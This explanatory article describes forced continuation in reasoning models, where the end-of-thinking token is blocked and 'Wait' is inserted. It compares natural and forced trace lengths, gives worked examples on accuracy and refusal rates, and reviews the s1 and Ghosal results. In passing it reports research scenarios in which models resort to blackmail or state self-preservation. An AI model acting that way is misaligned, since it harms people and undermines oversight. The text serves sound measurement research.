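# Forced continuation of language model reasoning, and whether forced long traces can stand in for natural ones

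## What forced continuation is and how it is done

Forced continuation is a technique for making a reasoning model think for longer than it otherwise would. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. The model normally ends the trace itself by producing a special end-of-thinking token, and then begins its answer. An experimenter can block that token, usually putting a word such as "Wait" in its place, so that the model continues its reasoning.

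Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made forced continuation widely known in *s1*, where it raised a model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 50% to 57%. They combined it with cutting a trace off at a limit and called the combined method "budget forcing". Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier. Researchers have since also used forced continuation in experiments, to set the length of a model's reasoning on a question of their choosing and see what else changes.

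### How a trace begins and ends

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model reads its context, meaning the question plus all the text so far, and gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j)}$$

The software that runs the model then picks one token. It may take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the token to the context and the cycle starts again.

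In a reasoning model, this single stream of tokens has two parts, a trace and an answer. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual process, in which the model writes the trace token by token until it produces the end-of-thinking token. It then writes the answer, with the question and trace in its context, until it produces an end-of-sequence token. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, write this as $x \to z \to y$, where $x$ is the question, $z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is a trace drawn from the model $\pi$, and $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)$ is the answer. In many models the chat template, the fixed text that the software wraps around a user's question, already contains the marker that opens the trace, so the model determines only where the trace ends.

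The end-of-thinking token has a logit at every step, like any other token. The trace ends at the first step where the software picks that token, which is all that "the model decides to stop" means here. Under random sampling, that step varies between runs, so a model's natural traces for the same question vary in length, sometimes widely. Muennighoff and colleagues resampled traces for competition problems until each was under 3,500 tokens, which took an average of 655 tries per sample.

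### The procedure

1. Generate the trace as usual and watch for an attempt to stop, which is a step where the next token would be the end-of-thinking token.
2. Keep that token out of the context. The software can set its logit to minus infinity, so that its probability becomes zero and every other token's probability grows by the factor $1/(1-p_{\text{end}})$. Or it can halt generation at that point and delete the token.
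3. Add a continuation cue, most often "Wait", to the end of the trace. This step is optional.
4. Resume sampling from the lengthened context.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until the number of blocked attempts, or the number of tokens in the trace, reaches a target fixed in advance.
6. Let the end-of-thinking token through, or insert it, and have the model write its answer.

None of this changes the model's weights, and the code is short. The version in the s1 project's repository (simplescaling, 2025) halts generation at the stop token, appends "Wait" to the text so far, and submits the result as a new prompt, requiring at least one more token. It doesn't change any token probabilities. One variable sets how many stops to ignore. The code subtracts the tokens already generated from a total limit of 32,000, which leaves room for the answer in a model that can write at most 32,768.

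After step 3, the trace in the context reads as if the model had written "Wait" itself. The inserted word is the same token as a "Wait" the model samples, and nothing marks it as inserted. All later text depends on it just as it would on a sampled "Wait".

Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate the loop with the question "How many r in raspberry?" Their model, s1-32B, goes through the word letter by letter and keeps a running count. It lists "e" as the sixth letter, "r" as the seventh and "y" as the eighth, which skips one r of the double r, so it counts only 2. The model then produces its end-of-thinking token, but the experimenters suppress it and append "Wait". The model continues with a comma and a proposal to re-read the question carefully. It spells the word out in full, counts again and gets 3. In its final response, it attributes the earlier 2 to a quick reading of the word.

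The comma shows that the model continued "Wait" as the opening of its own sentence. The example is weak evidence because it is a single case chosen to show the method working. It also doesn't show why the method worked. The model got more tokens in which to count, but it also got a word that writers tend to use just before they correct themselves. An experimenter following the procedure inserts that word after right answers as well as wrong ones.

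The last step of the procedure, closing the reasoning block before asking for an answer, can greatly affect the measured result. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six open models an easy task with an exact solution, which was to pick the bid with the highest expected profit from a short menu of auction bids with stated chances of winning. They forced 768 tokens of output, then asked for a choice both with the reasoning block still open and after inserting the model's own end-of-thinking marker. The score was the share of the gap between the same model without reasoning and an exact calculator that the forced reasoning closed. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the weakest of the six, scored 42% with the block open and 84% with it closed on menus built from eBay prices, and 24% and 81% on menus from a simulated advertising market. An experimenter who forgot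 to close the block would have wrongly attributed the lower scores to the model's reasoning.

### Variants

What varies from study to study is mainly the rule for when to stop forcing, and whether the experimenter adds any words.

The experimenter can fix the number of cues by blocking a set number of the model's attempts to stop and then letting the next one pass. Muennighoff and colleagues tried blocking two, four and six attempts. Ghosal and colleagues also blocked stops, inserting "Wait" an increasing number of times, with no token limit except the model's maximum of about 32,000. Each blocked stop leaves one inserted word in the context, at the point where the model would have ended its trace. The number of cues doesn't fix the trace's length, because the model may write a long passage or a single line after each one.

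The experimenter can instead set a minimum length in tokens and block every attempt to stop before the trace reaches it. The trace then ends the next time the model tries to stop. The number of cues in the context therefore depends on the model. A trace that would have reached the minimum anyway contains none, while one that would have been short may contain many.

Forcing an exact length means setting a maximum as well as a minimum. Ghosal and colleagues kept appending "Wait" until the trace reached a target between 256 and 16,384 tokens, then ended the reasoning there. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) does the same, appending "Wait" when the model stops early and forcing a closing marker when the budget runs out. Some of the resulting traces contain added cues, while others contain none and break off mid-argument because the target was shorter than their natural length. A curve of accuracy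 against exact length therefore mixes two interventions, with truncation dominating at short lengths and forced continuation at long ones.

Khaleti and colleagues also fixed exact lengths, from 0 to 768 tokens, but they suppressed the end-of-sequence token, which ends the whole output, rather than the end-of-thinking marker. A model could thus close its reasoning at token 500, write an answer, and keep producing text until it reached the set length. This method forces output, which is only sometimes reasoning. Because they used greedy decoding, a 512-token run is the first part of the 768-token run on the same prompt, so they could watch the same trace grow.

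In its purest form, the technique adds no cue. Muennighoff and colleagues call the cue optional and tested the version without it. Every word in the resulting trace comes from the model, but the trace still isn't natural, because each time the model was about to end its reasoning, the software took a different token instead and the model continued from there.

Experimenters can also reopen a trace after the model has answered. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) let a model finish, deleted its final answer and the end-of-thinking marker, appended "Wait" and had the model continue the trace, up to four times. Deleting the answer gave the model the same context as if they had blocked the end-of-thinking marker when it first appeared. If the answer had stayed, the model would have been reasoning about a conclusion it had already given. This method yields both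 a natural trace with its answer and a forced extension of the same trace, so experimenters can compare the two as a pair. Up to four reopenings lengthened the average output by only 2,600 to 2,700 tokens, under a ceiling of 64,000.

*SkillFactory* (2025) trained a model to mark each new attempt at a problem with a tag, then extended finished attempts by inserting that tag before the closing marker, where others would insert "Wait". The tag prompts the model to make a fresh attempt, whereas "Wait" suggests a mistake in the old one. The model first had 4,096 tokens and could then continue to a total of 8,192.

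### Four sources of length

A model can produce a long trace without being forced to, and interference can also make a trace short. We therefore need to distinguish four sources of length.

| Source of length | What fixes the stopping point | Text the model did not sample |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | The model's own end-of-thinking token | None besides the question and template |
| Prompted budget | The model's own end-of-thinking token, under an instruction or setting | The instruction or setting, ahead of the trace |
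| Truncation | A token limit | A closing marker and often an answer cue, at the end of the trace |
| Forced continuation | A count of blocked stops or a token minimum | Usually one cue per blocked stop, inside the trace |

Stating a token budget in the prompt is the gentlest way to impose length, and the least reliable. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told a Qwen3.5-4B model at the start of its trace that it had a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, its mean response shrank from 27,300 tokens to 23,400. A stated budget of 16,000 gave the same mean, so the number had almost no effect. Muennighoff and colleagues found that stating a token limit in the prompt kept their model within bounds in 40% of evaluation runs, and traced the failure to the model's inability to count tokens. Training helps somewhat. A version of Qwen3.5-4B that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with the 4,000-token notice cut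 its responses from 5,600 tokens to 2,500 when the notice was present, but it also answered fewer problems correctly.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one way to truncate a trace at an exact token budget. A counter tracks the tokens in the trace, and when it reaches the budget, the software sets every logit except that of the closing token to minus infinity. This is the reverse of step 2 above. Zavidnyi and colleagues also insert an answer cue, then allow the model only 120 tokens for competition mathematics and 16 for multiple-choice science questions, so that it can't resume its reasoning inside the answer.

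Muennighoff and colleagues meant "budget forcing" to cover both truncation and forced continuation, but several later papers, including *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, *Token Budget Saturation* and *ThinkBit* (2026), use it for truncation alone. A result labelled "budget forcing" may therefore involve no forced continuation, and only the description of the method shows whether it does.

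### Who can run it

To force continuation, an experimenter must either control decoding, which in practice means running the model's weights on their own machine, or use a developer's interface that lets them write into the model's trace and have the model continue from there. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both.

Outside researchers currently cannot force continuation in Anthropic's closed models. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that prefilling the model's turn (writing its opening words for it) returns an error, as does requesting a fixed thinking budget. The model determines when and how much to think, and developers can only choose among five levels of effort. Reopening a finished trace is no easier, because Anthropic returns the reasoning as encrypted blocks and, on current models, hides the text unless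 the user asks for a summary. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* instructs developers to send earlier turns back exactly as they received them, and says that each block is tied to the conversation before it. Older Claude models didn't allow the procedure either, because in October 2025 Anthropic allowed prefilling only with extended thinking switched off.

The remaining option is a prompted budget. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls the effort level "soft guidance", and its *Extended thinking* describes the token budget on earlier models as a target that the model may miss. According to the migration guide, a line asking for a direct answer without deliberation usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1 but doesn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. OpenAI also gives developers an effort setting for GPT-6.2 Astra. A user of any of these models can reply "Wait, are you sure?"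 after the answer arrives, but the model then starts a new trace in response to the user's doubt, so this doesn't test forced continuation.

Staff at these companies control decoding and could run the procedure on their own models. Most published experiments have come from people without that access, who used relatively small models. Muennighoff and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model they had built by training an open Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples. Ghosal and colleagues used three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, Khaleti and colleagues used six of 4 to 14 billion, and Zavidnyi and colleagues used three that were smaller still.

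Differences in training, as well as size, may keep these results from carrying over to the strongest systems. All three models that Ghosal and colleagues tested are distilled, meaning that their makers trained them to imitate traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, surveyed work on shortening traces and found distilled R1 models among the most common test subjects there too. They also cite work in which distilled models obeyed an instruction to skip the reasoning, while models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned anyway. The two kinds may well also respond differently when they are prevented from stopping. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, examine whether the technique generalises across model families and report that it helps in some cases but not in others.

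### The measurement question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses a harmful request less often when it reasons for 10,000 tokens than when it reasons for 1,000. The researcher could sample many traces and sort them by length, which gives draws from $\pi(z \mid x, |z| = n)$, the distribution of traces that the model itself closed after $n$ tokens. Long traces may be rare, and they may differ from short ones in more than length. Forced continuation can make a long trace out of almost any short one, without waiting for one to occur naturally. The result is a trace that the model had closed at some earlier point, followed by the text it writes when it is prevented from closing. In most versions, a word that the model didn't choose is inserted before this added text.

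A forced trace and a natural trace that are both $n$ tokens long would sit at the same point on a plot's length axis. Khaleti and colleagues use forcing as a measurement tool and treat the unforced result as the one that matters for deployment. This is sensible if measurements from forced traces also hold for natural ones. They might hold for accuracy on mathematics but not for alignment-relevant behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, honesty, or stated acceptance of being shut down, where a hint of doubt in the trace could itself change the outcome.

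## What natural and forced length each measure

Sorting a model's own traces by length gives a different curve from forcing its traces to a set length, because observing a quantity is different from setting it. Similarly, patients who spend a month in hospital die more often than patients who spend a day there, mostly because they were sicker when they arrived. Keeping the one-day patients in for a month would not give them the month-long patients' death rate.

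### The two curves

Let $L$ be the length at which a run ends by itself, and let $Y$ be its outcome, scored 1 for a correct answer (or a refusal) and 0 otherwise. The natural curve is the average outcome among the runs that happened to reach length $n$ and stop there:

$$N(n) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid L = n]$$

The bar means "among the runs where". In practice, researchers average the outcomes within each band of lengths. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated a closely related curve, with $L \le n$ in place of $L = n$, when they resampled traces to fit under a limit.

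The forced curve is the average outcome when the experimenter extends every shorter run to at least $n$ tokens with a continuation cue $c$:

$$F_c(n) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\text{length} \ge n,\ c)]$$

The $do(\cdot)$ operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, marks a variable that an experimenter has set. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses it to define how much a single reasoning step contributes to an answer, and it can also be applied to length. For a given set of questions, a model has one natural curve and a separate forced curve for each cue.

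### What makes a natural trace long

Most test sets mix easy and hard questions, so the natural curve is a weighted average over questions $x$:

$$N(n) = \sum_x P(x \mid L = n)\; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, L = n]$$

The weights shift towards hard questions as $n$ grows, which can lower the curve by itself. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% at 2,000 tokens to 95% at 6,000 on an easy question, and from 30% to 40% on a hard one. If nine in ten of the 2,000-token runs are on the easy question and nine in ten of the 6,000-token runs are on the hard one, the pooled accuracy falls from 84% to 45.5%. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears inside the subgroups formed by a confounding variable.

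Length tracks difficulty closely enough that researchers use it as a measure. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured questions with long traces when picking hard training examples. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) found a consistent relation between length and accuracy in models that handle images as well as text, and proposes predicting a trace's length from the prompt alone. Incorrect traces also tend to be longer. Across four benchmarks, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, though the two distributions overlapped a great deal. On a set of mathematics problems, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that output length could pick out the right answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong answer 84% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Length worked about as well for models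 with no reasoning training, but less well for all eight models when the type of question changed.

Trace length can predict accuracy without affecting it, and one way to check is to compare traces of the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, drew 16 traces per question from each of ten models and subtracted each question's averages, leaving only the differences within a question. Shorter traces were still more accurate for most models, most consistently on the harder mathematics problems. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, controlled for difficulty by ranking five traces per question by length, so every point on their natural curve includes each question once.

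The relationship between trace length and accuracy within a question varies from question to question. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy barely changed with length on the easiest and hardest questions. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct trace. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the traces for each science question at their median length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent with one another. Length can therefore be nearly unrelated to one behaviour and closely related to another in the same set of traces.

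Much of the link between length and wrong answers that remains after controlling for difficulty seems to come from early mistakes. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from two small models and traced the long ones to errors such as starting on a wrong solution path. They then cut incorrect responses at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and had the model continue from each cut. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% already gave much lower accuracy than starting afresh. The early mistake causes both the wrong answer and the length, because the model keeps generating attempts to recover. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues deleted the last abandoned branch from failed traces, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in 24% of continuations, compared with 10% when the branch was left in. They edited only traces that had ended in a wrong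 answer, so the gain on an average trace is probably smaller.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, come closest to isolating the effect of length without forcing it. They picked pairs of a model's own samples that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, but the relationship fell to about zero when the plan was held fixed. Pooled over 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer member of a pair was half a percentage point less accurate. Distilled DeepSeek models were an exception. Their longer traces were about two points more accurate, and those that did better than their shorter counterparts contained more checking.

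Extra reasoning may still do some harm itself. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) documents traces that reach a correct answer, continue, and end with a wrong one, at rates that vary widely between models and benchmarks. A natural curve combines this harm with the effects of difficulty and early error, and its shape doesn't show how much each contributes. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports strong negative correlations between length and accuracy but leaves open whether long responses reflect hard questions or introduce errors themselves.

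### What forcing changes besides length

Forcing removes the confounding because every question stays in the sample at every value of $n$, and each run keeps its original beginning, good or bad. But forcing also changes the wording of the trace and continues it past the point where the model would have stopped.

The effect of overriding the stop can be written down exactly for the version with no cue. Let $e_t$ be the probability of the end-of-thinking token at step $t$. Blocking that token, which scales up all the others by $1/(1-e_t)$, is the same as sampling from the model on condition that it doesn't stop at that step. A single blocked stop therefore produces text that the model could have produced naturally from the same point. Over a whole trace, though, the factors multiply. Compared with the natural traces for the same question that run past $n$ tokens, forcing changes the frequency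 of each particular trace by the ratio

$$\frac{P_{\text{forced}}(z_{1:n})}{P(z_{1:n} \mid L \ge n)} = \frac{P(L \ge n)}{\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)}$$

where $z_{1:n}$ is its first $n$ tokens and $L \ge n$ means that no stop occurred in them. The numerator is the same for every trace. The denominator is small for a trace in which the model had, at some step, almost certainly finished. If the closing token had a probability of 0.99 at one step, that trace is 100 times as common in the forced sample, relative to a trace where the probability stayed near zero. A forced sample therefore consists largely of continuations that natural sampling almost never produces, even when the experimenter adds no word at all.

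A cue moves the text further from what the model would have written, and even neutral insertions can change how long the model reasons. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), inserting random characters or unrelated text into traces often lengthened the reasoning by more than 50%, not counting the insertion. Paraphrasing the trace so far shortened the reasoning by about 60% in most models.

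An experimenter can also change a trace's length while letting the model end it, although the wording still changes. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced the first token of a trace, for example "Okay" with "First". In one setting, this cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's remaining reasoning from about 2,760 tokens to 2,090, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.7%.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher samples 100 runs. Sixty stop at 2,000 tokens, and 54 of them are right (90%). Forty stop at 6,000 tokens, and 16 of them are right (40%). The researcher then makes every run continue to at least 6,000 tokens, and the added text changes no answers.

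| | 2,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Natural curve | 54 of 60 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Forced curve, if no answer changes | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Forced curve, if forcing spoils six right answers | 70 of 100 (70%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

The natural curve drops by 50 points and the forced curve is flat, although both describe the same model on the same questions. The long natural runs did worse for reasons that were present before they became long. Those reasons could be hard questions or early errors on a single question, since either would produce the same curves.

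A minimum length leaves some runs alone. The 40 long runs had already reached 6,000 tokens, so the forced point at 6,000 mixes them with the 60 extended ones. In general,

$$F_c(n) = P(L \ge n)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid L \ge n] + P(L < n)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_{n,c} \mid L < n]$$

where $Y_{n,c}$ is the outcome after extension. In the table's second row this is $0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 90\% = 70\%$. The mixing also dilutes any effect. In the last row, accuracy among the extended runs fell by ten points, from 90% to 80%, but the curve shows a fall of only six. As $n$ rises, more runs fall below the minimum, so the curve can bend simply because forcing reaches more of them. Reporting the extended runs separately solves this. It also shows how far apart two traces of equal length can be, since in the second row an extended trace of 6,000 tokens is right 90% of the time and a natural one 40%.

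Extending only the failures can overstate the benefit of length. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) sets out to test causation by rerunning failed coding attempts with a larger budget of reasoning steps. A failed attempt can only stay failed or improve, and some would succeed on a second try with the old budget, so only recoveries beyond that rate count as an effect of length.

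A prompted token budget is an unreliable measure of how long a model reasons. In a study of cognitive biases, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437, 575 and 620 tokens on average, and GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at every ceiling. Kraishan therefore measured bias against the tokens each model actually used. This reintroduces some confounding, because the model helps determine how many tokens it uses. Kraishan fitted a separate slope for each test item, which removes differences in difficulty between items but not differences in how the runs on an item began.

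### The same reasoning in a refusal test

Suppose a researcher measures refusals on 100 requests, some plainly harmful and some ambiguous. In 80 runs, the model decides within 500 tokens and refuses 76 times (95%). In the other 20, it spends 3,000 tokens weighing the user's possible reasons against the possible harm, and refuses 10 times (50%). The natural curve falls from 95% to 50%, but this drop alone doesn't show that longer reasoning makes the model less likely to refuse. If extending the short runs to 3,000 tokens changes no outcomes, the forced curve stays at 86%, the refusal rate across all 100 requests.

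Forcing could also make refusals fall because inserting "Wait" straight after a decision to refuse can prompt the model to reconsider. If eight refusals turn into compliance, the forced rate drops to 78%. Both curves would then fall, but neither would confirm the other, because the natural curve falls when conflicted cases run long and the forced curve falls because of the inserted word. The natural curve remains the better guide to where the model fails in use, since 10 of its 14 failures occurred in the 20 long runs.

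Experiments support the assumption that conflict lengthens reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models reflect longer when a first guess about the answer conflicts with their later reasoning, and that injecting such a guess changed how much they reflected.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found this kind of confounding in an alignment measurement in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a bad one. Many models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. In most models outside the Qwen family, longer traces showed less of this bias, but this correlation was confounded by the model's first estimate. Most models reasoned longer when their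 first estimate fell on the bad side, and a first estimate tends to anchor the final one. Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort ended on the good side 92% of the time after starting there, and 48% after starting on the bad side. Starting on the bad side therefore led to both longer traces and lower bias. Raising the effort setting also lowered bias, and the starting point can't explain that, because the researchers chose the setting. Natural and imposed length were both associated with lower bias, but the correlation with natural length would have been a poor estimate of the effect of raising effort.

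### Four conditions for substitution

A forced trace of $n$ tokens can replace a natural one if the behaviour under study comes out the same way equally often in both. Four conditions together would justify the replacement:

1. The decision to stop says nothing about the behaviour.
2. The cue does not push the answer.
3. The added text resembles what the model writes when it continues by itself.
4. The score does not rise with length alone.

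**The decision to stop.** For accuracy, this condition is false in general. Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, observed that correct traces often reach a confident answer early, while incorrect ones tend to be long and unproductive. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that accuracy and the model's stated confidence both fall as traces get longer. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) gave models a ready-made trace stating that the thinking was finished. The models assigned this text a much lower probability on questions where they then kept reasoning.

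The point where a model stops on its own is an imperfect signal, however. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. Using these predictions to decide when to stop cut token use by 24% with no loss of accuracy, so the activations contained usable information that the model's own stopping didn't reflect.

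*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) asked a model for trial answers partway through its reasoning and found that further reasoning helped most when confidence in the trial answer was low, and added little once it was high. If models tend to stop when they are confident, forced continuation adds reasoning where it helps least. Accuracy could then stay flat as forced length increases, even if extra reasoning is valuable in the traces that run long naturally.

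The condition is doubtful for refusals or honesty wherever conflict lengthens the trace. It is more plausible where length depends mainly on how fully the model spells out a fixed plan, as in Wang and Reid's matched pairs. A researcher can check it easily by sampling natural traces for each question and comparing the behaviour in the short and long ones.

The cue "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, so the condition is least plausible for behaviours that depend on whether the model sticks to its first judgement.

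Some evidence points the other way. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt, a pause or a question into traces from scenarios in which models resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, and the rates of both behaviors barely changed. This is only partly reassuring for forced continuation, because the sentences were inserted mid-argument, while forced continuation adds text after the conclusion, when the model has a finished decision to reopen.

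Macar and colleagues also resampled traces until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects than handwritten ones, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences left the nearby plan unchanged, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. An inserted doubt can therefore have a much smaller effect than one the model produces itself.

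The same holds for the word "Wait". *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that, in the responses that used it most, models had given it an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. At a blocked stop, by contrast, the model usually favoured the token that ends its reasoning. A model's own "Wait" also carries information about the reasoning around it, which is lost when an experimenter inserts the word at every stop. When Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint at a wrong answer, "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces that followed the hint without mentioning it.

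Text sampled after a cue should be closer to natural than text written elsewhere and pasted in. Wang and Reid tested 335 long rewrites of traces by checking whether the target model would have sampled the same tokens. Every rewrite failed at the first token, even when the same model had written it under a different prompt. In forced continuation, only the cue comes from outside the model. How natural the rest is depends on whether the model still has something to work on, which is less likely the more often the experimenter has blocked it from stopping.

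Some scores rise with length even when the model's inclinations stay the same. Suppose a judge flags a trace if it contains any statement of self-preservation, and each 1,000 tokens has an independent 2% chance of containing one. The judge flags 2% of traces at 1,000 tokens and $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ at 10,000. Betley and colleagues used a judge with this kind of rule, which counts a trace as admitting influence if it does so once, even if the model denies it elsewhere. The rule suits their purpose, which was to learn whether a reader would be warned, but it gives a long trace more chances to qualify. Scoring the final answer, or counting statements per 1,000 tokens, avoids the problem.

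Length can also change how often the model does something that the score counts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b declining to answer a factual question at low effort and inventing an answer at higher effort. A model that attempts more questions hallucinates more in total, even if each attempt is no less reliable. Ghosal and colleagues similarly propose that forced thinking improves accuracy at first only because it spreads the model's answers more widely. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer reasoning predicted biased outputs even after controlling for a separate overthinking label. But its traces were natural, so the association could come from the questions, the model's reasoning or the extra text.

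*U-Space* tests for the mechanical effect of length. It keeps the question and answer fixed, lengthens the reasoning between them with text that should not change the model's certainty, and records how each measure of uncertainty changes. Researchers could run the same test on a safety score before plotting it against length. If padding raises the score, it will rise on both the natural and forced curves, so their agreement will not be evidence that forced traces can replace natural ones.

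## Accuracy experiments with forced continuation

When a task has a known answer, the grader checks only the final answer, so extra text can't raise the score by itself. Accuracy experiments therefore test fairly directly whether forced continuation leads a model to better conclusions. Accuracy rises in some cases and falls in others, by varying amounts. In one study, a model's accuracy on the same problems rose by five percentage points at first, then fell with more forcing to twelve points below its starting level.

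### The s1 result

Muennighoff and colleagues reported gains for s1-32B on three tests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems with whole-number answers, accuracy rose from 50.0% (15 problems) to 56.7% (17 problems). On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, it rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, a gain of about six questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, it rose from 92.6% to 93.0%, a gain of two questions.

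The AIME gain levelled off by the sixth blocked stop, when the average trace was about 7,300 tokens long. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking stops too often can make the model repeat itself in a loop instead of reasoning further.

A gain of two problems out of 30 could easily be chance. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) approximates the sampling variance of a benchmark score as $p(1-p)/(Qk)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, $Q$ the number of problems and $k$ the number of responses to each. For 30 problems at 50% accuracy, with one response each, the standard deviation is 9.1 points, which is larger than the gain. Muennighoff and colleagues also define a method's performance as its highest accuracy over all the lengths they tried, which favours whichever length happened to do well. Still, all three scores rose, so forcing probably corrected a few more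 of s1-32B's answers than it spoiled, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### A rise followed by a fall

Ghosal and colleagues extended traces much further. Their clearest result comes from the smallest of their three distilled models, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,320 grade-school word problems from GSM-8K. Without forced continuation, the model scored 82.2% with an average trace of 385 tokens. As they inserted "Wait" more often, accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

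The plots also include truncated traces, but all of those are shorter than the natural average. The rise and fall in accuracy both occur above that average, so both come from forced continuation. Every run gets the extra cues, so no unmodified runs dilute the effect. With 1,320 problems, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain either change.

The same model gained less on MATH-500. It scored 83.2% at its natural average of 2,657 tokens, about 1.5 points more at 4,983 tokens, and 78.3% at 16,109. Ghosal and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three datasets, the third being AIME 2024.

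In one of their examples, the model had to calculate the profit on a renovated house. It correctly answered $70,000 at its natural stop, and again after forcing had stretched the trace to about 5,000 tokens. At about 12,000 tokens, it wrongly answered that there was a $10,000 loss.

Forcing also used tokens less effectively than sampling separate traces. On GSM-8K, 16,000 tokens is enough for about 40 natural traces of average length. When Ghosal and colleagues used those tokens for separate traces and took the most common answer, accuracy rose 10.1 points above the natural score, to about 92%. Forcing a single trace to 16,000 tokens lowered accuracy to about 12 points below the natural score.

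### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion and attribute it to more varied answers. If the model's usual answer is wrong, varying its answers more will produce the right one more often, up to a point.

They illustrate this with a model in one dimension. Answers to a question follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward for an answer is a bell curve centred on the best answer, $\mu_r$, with variance $\sigma_r^2$. Write $s$ for the summed variances $\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2$ and $d$ for the distance $\mu_r-\mu_\pi$. The expected reward is then

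$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\; e^{-d^2/(2s)}$$

The exponential term grows with $s$, because a wider spread of answers covers more of the reward peak. The fraction in front shrinks with $s$, because a wider spread also puts more answers far from the peak. The derivative of the logarithm is

$$\frac{\partial \log \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s} = -\frac{1}{2s} + \frac{d^2}{2s^2}$$

which is zero at $s = d^2$. Expected reward therefore peaks when the summed variances equal the squared distance between the two means. If $\sigma_r^2$ alone is already larger than $d^2$, any added spread lowers the reward.

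This example uses a reward curve with variance 1. The model's answers are centred three units from the best answer in the middle column below, and on the best answer in the right-hand column.

| Variance of the model's answers | Expected reward, centre 3 units off | Expected reward, centre on target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 0.081 | 0.133 |
| 35 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| 99 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

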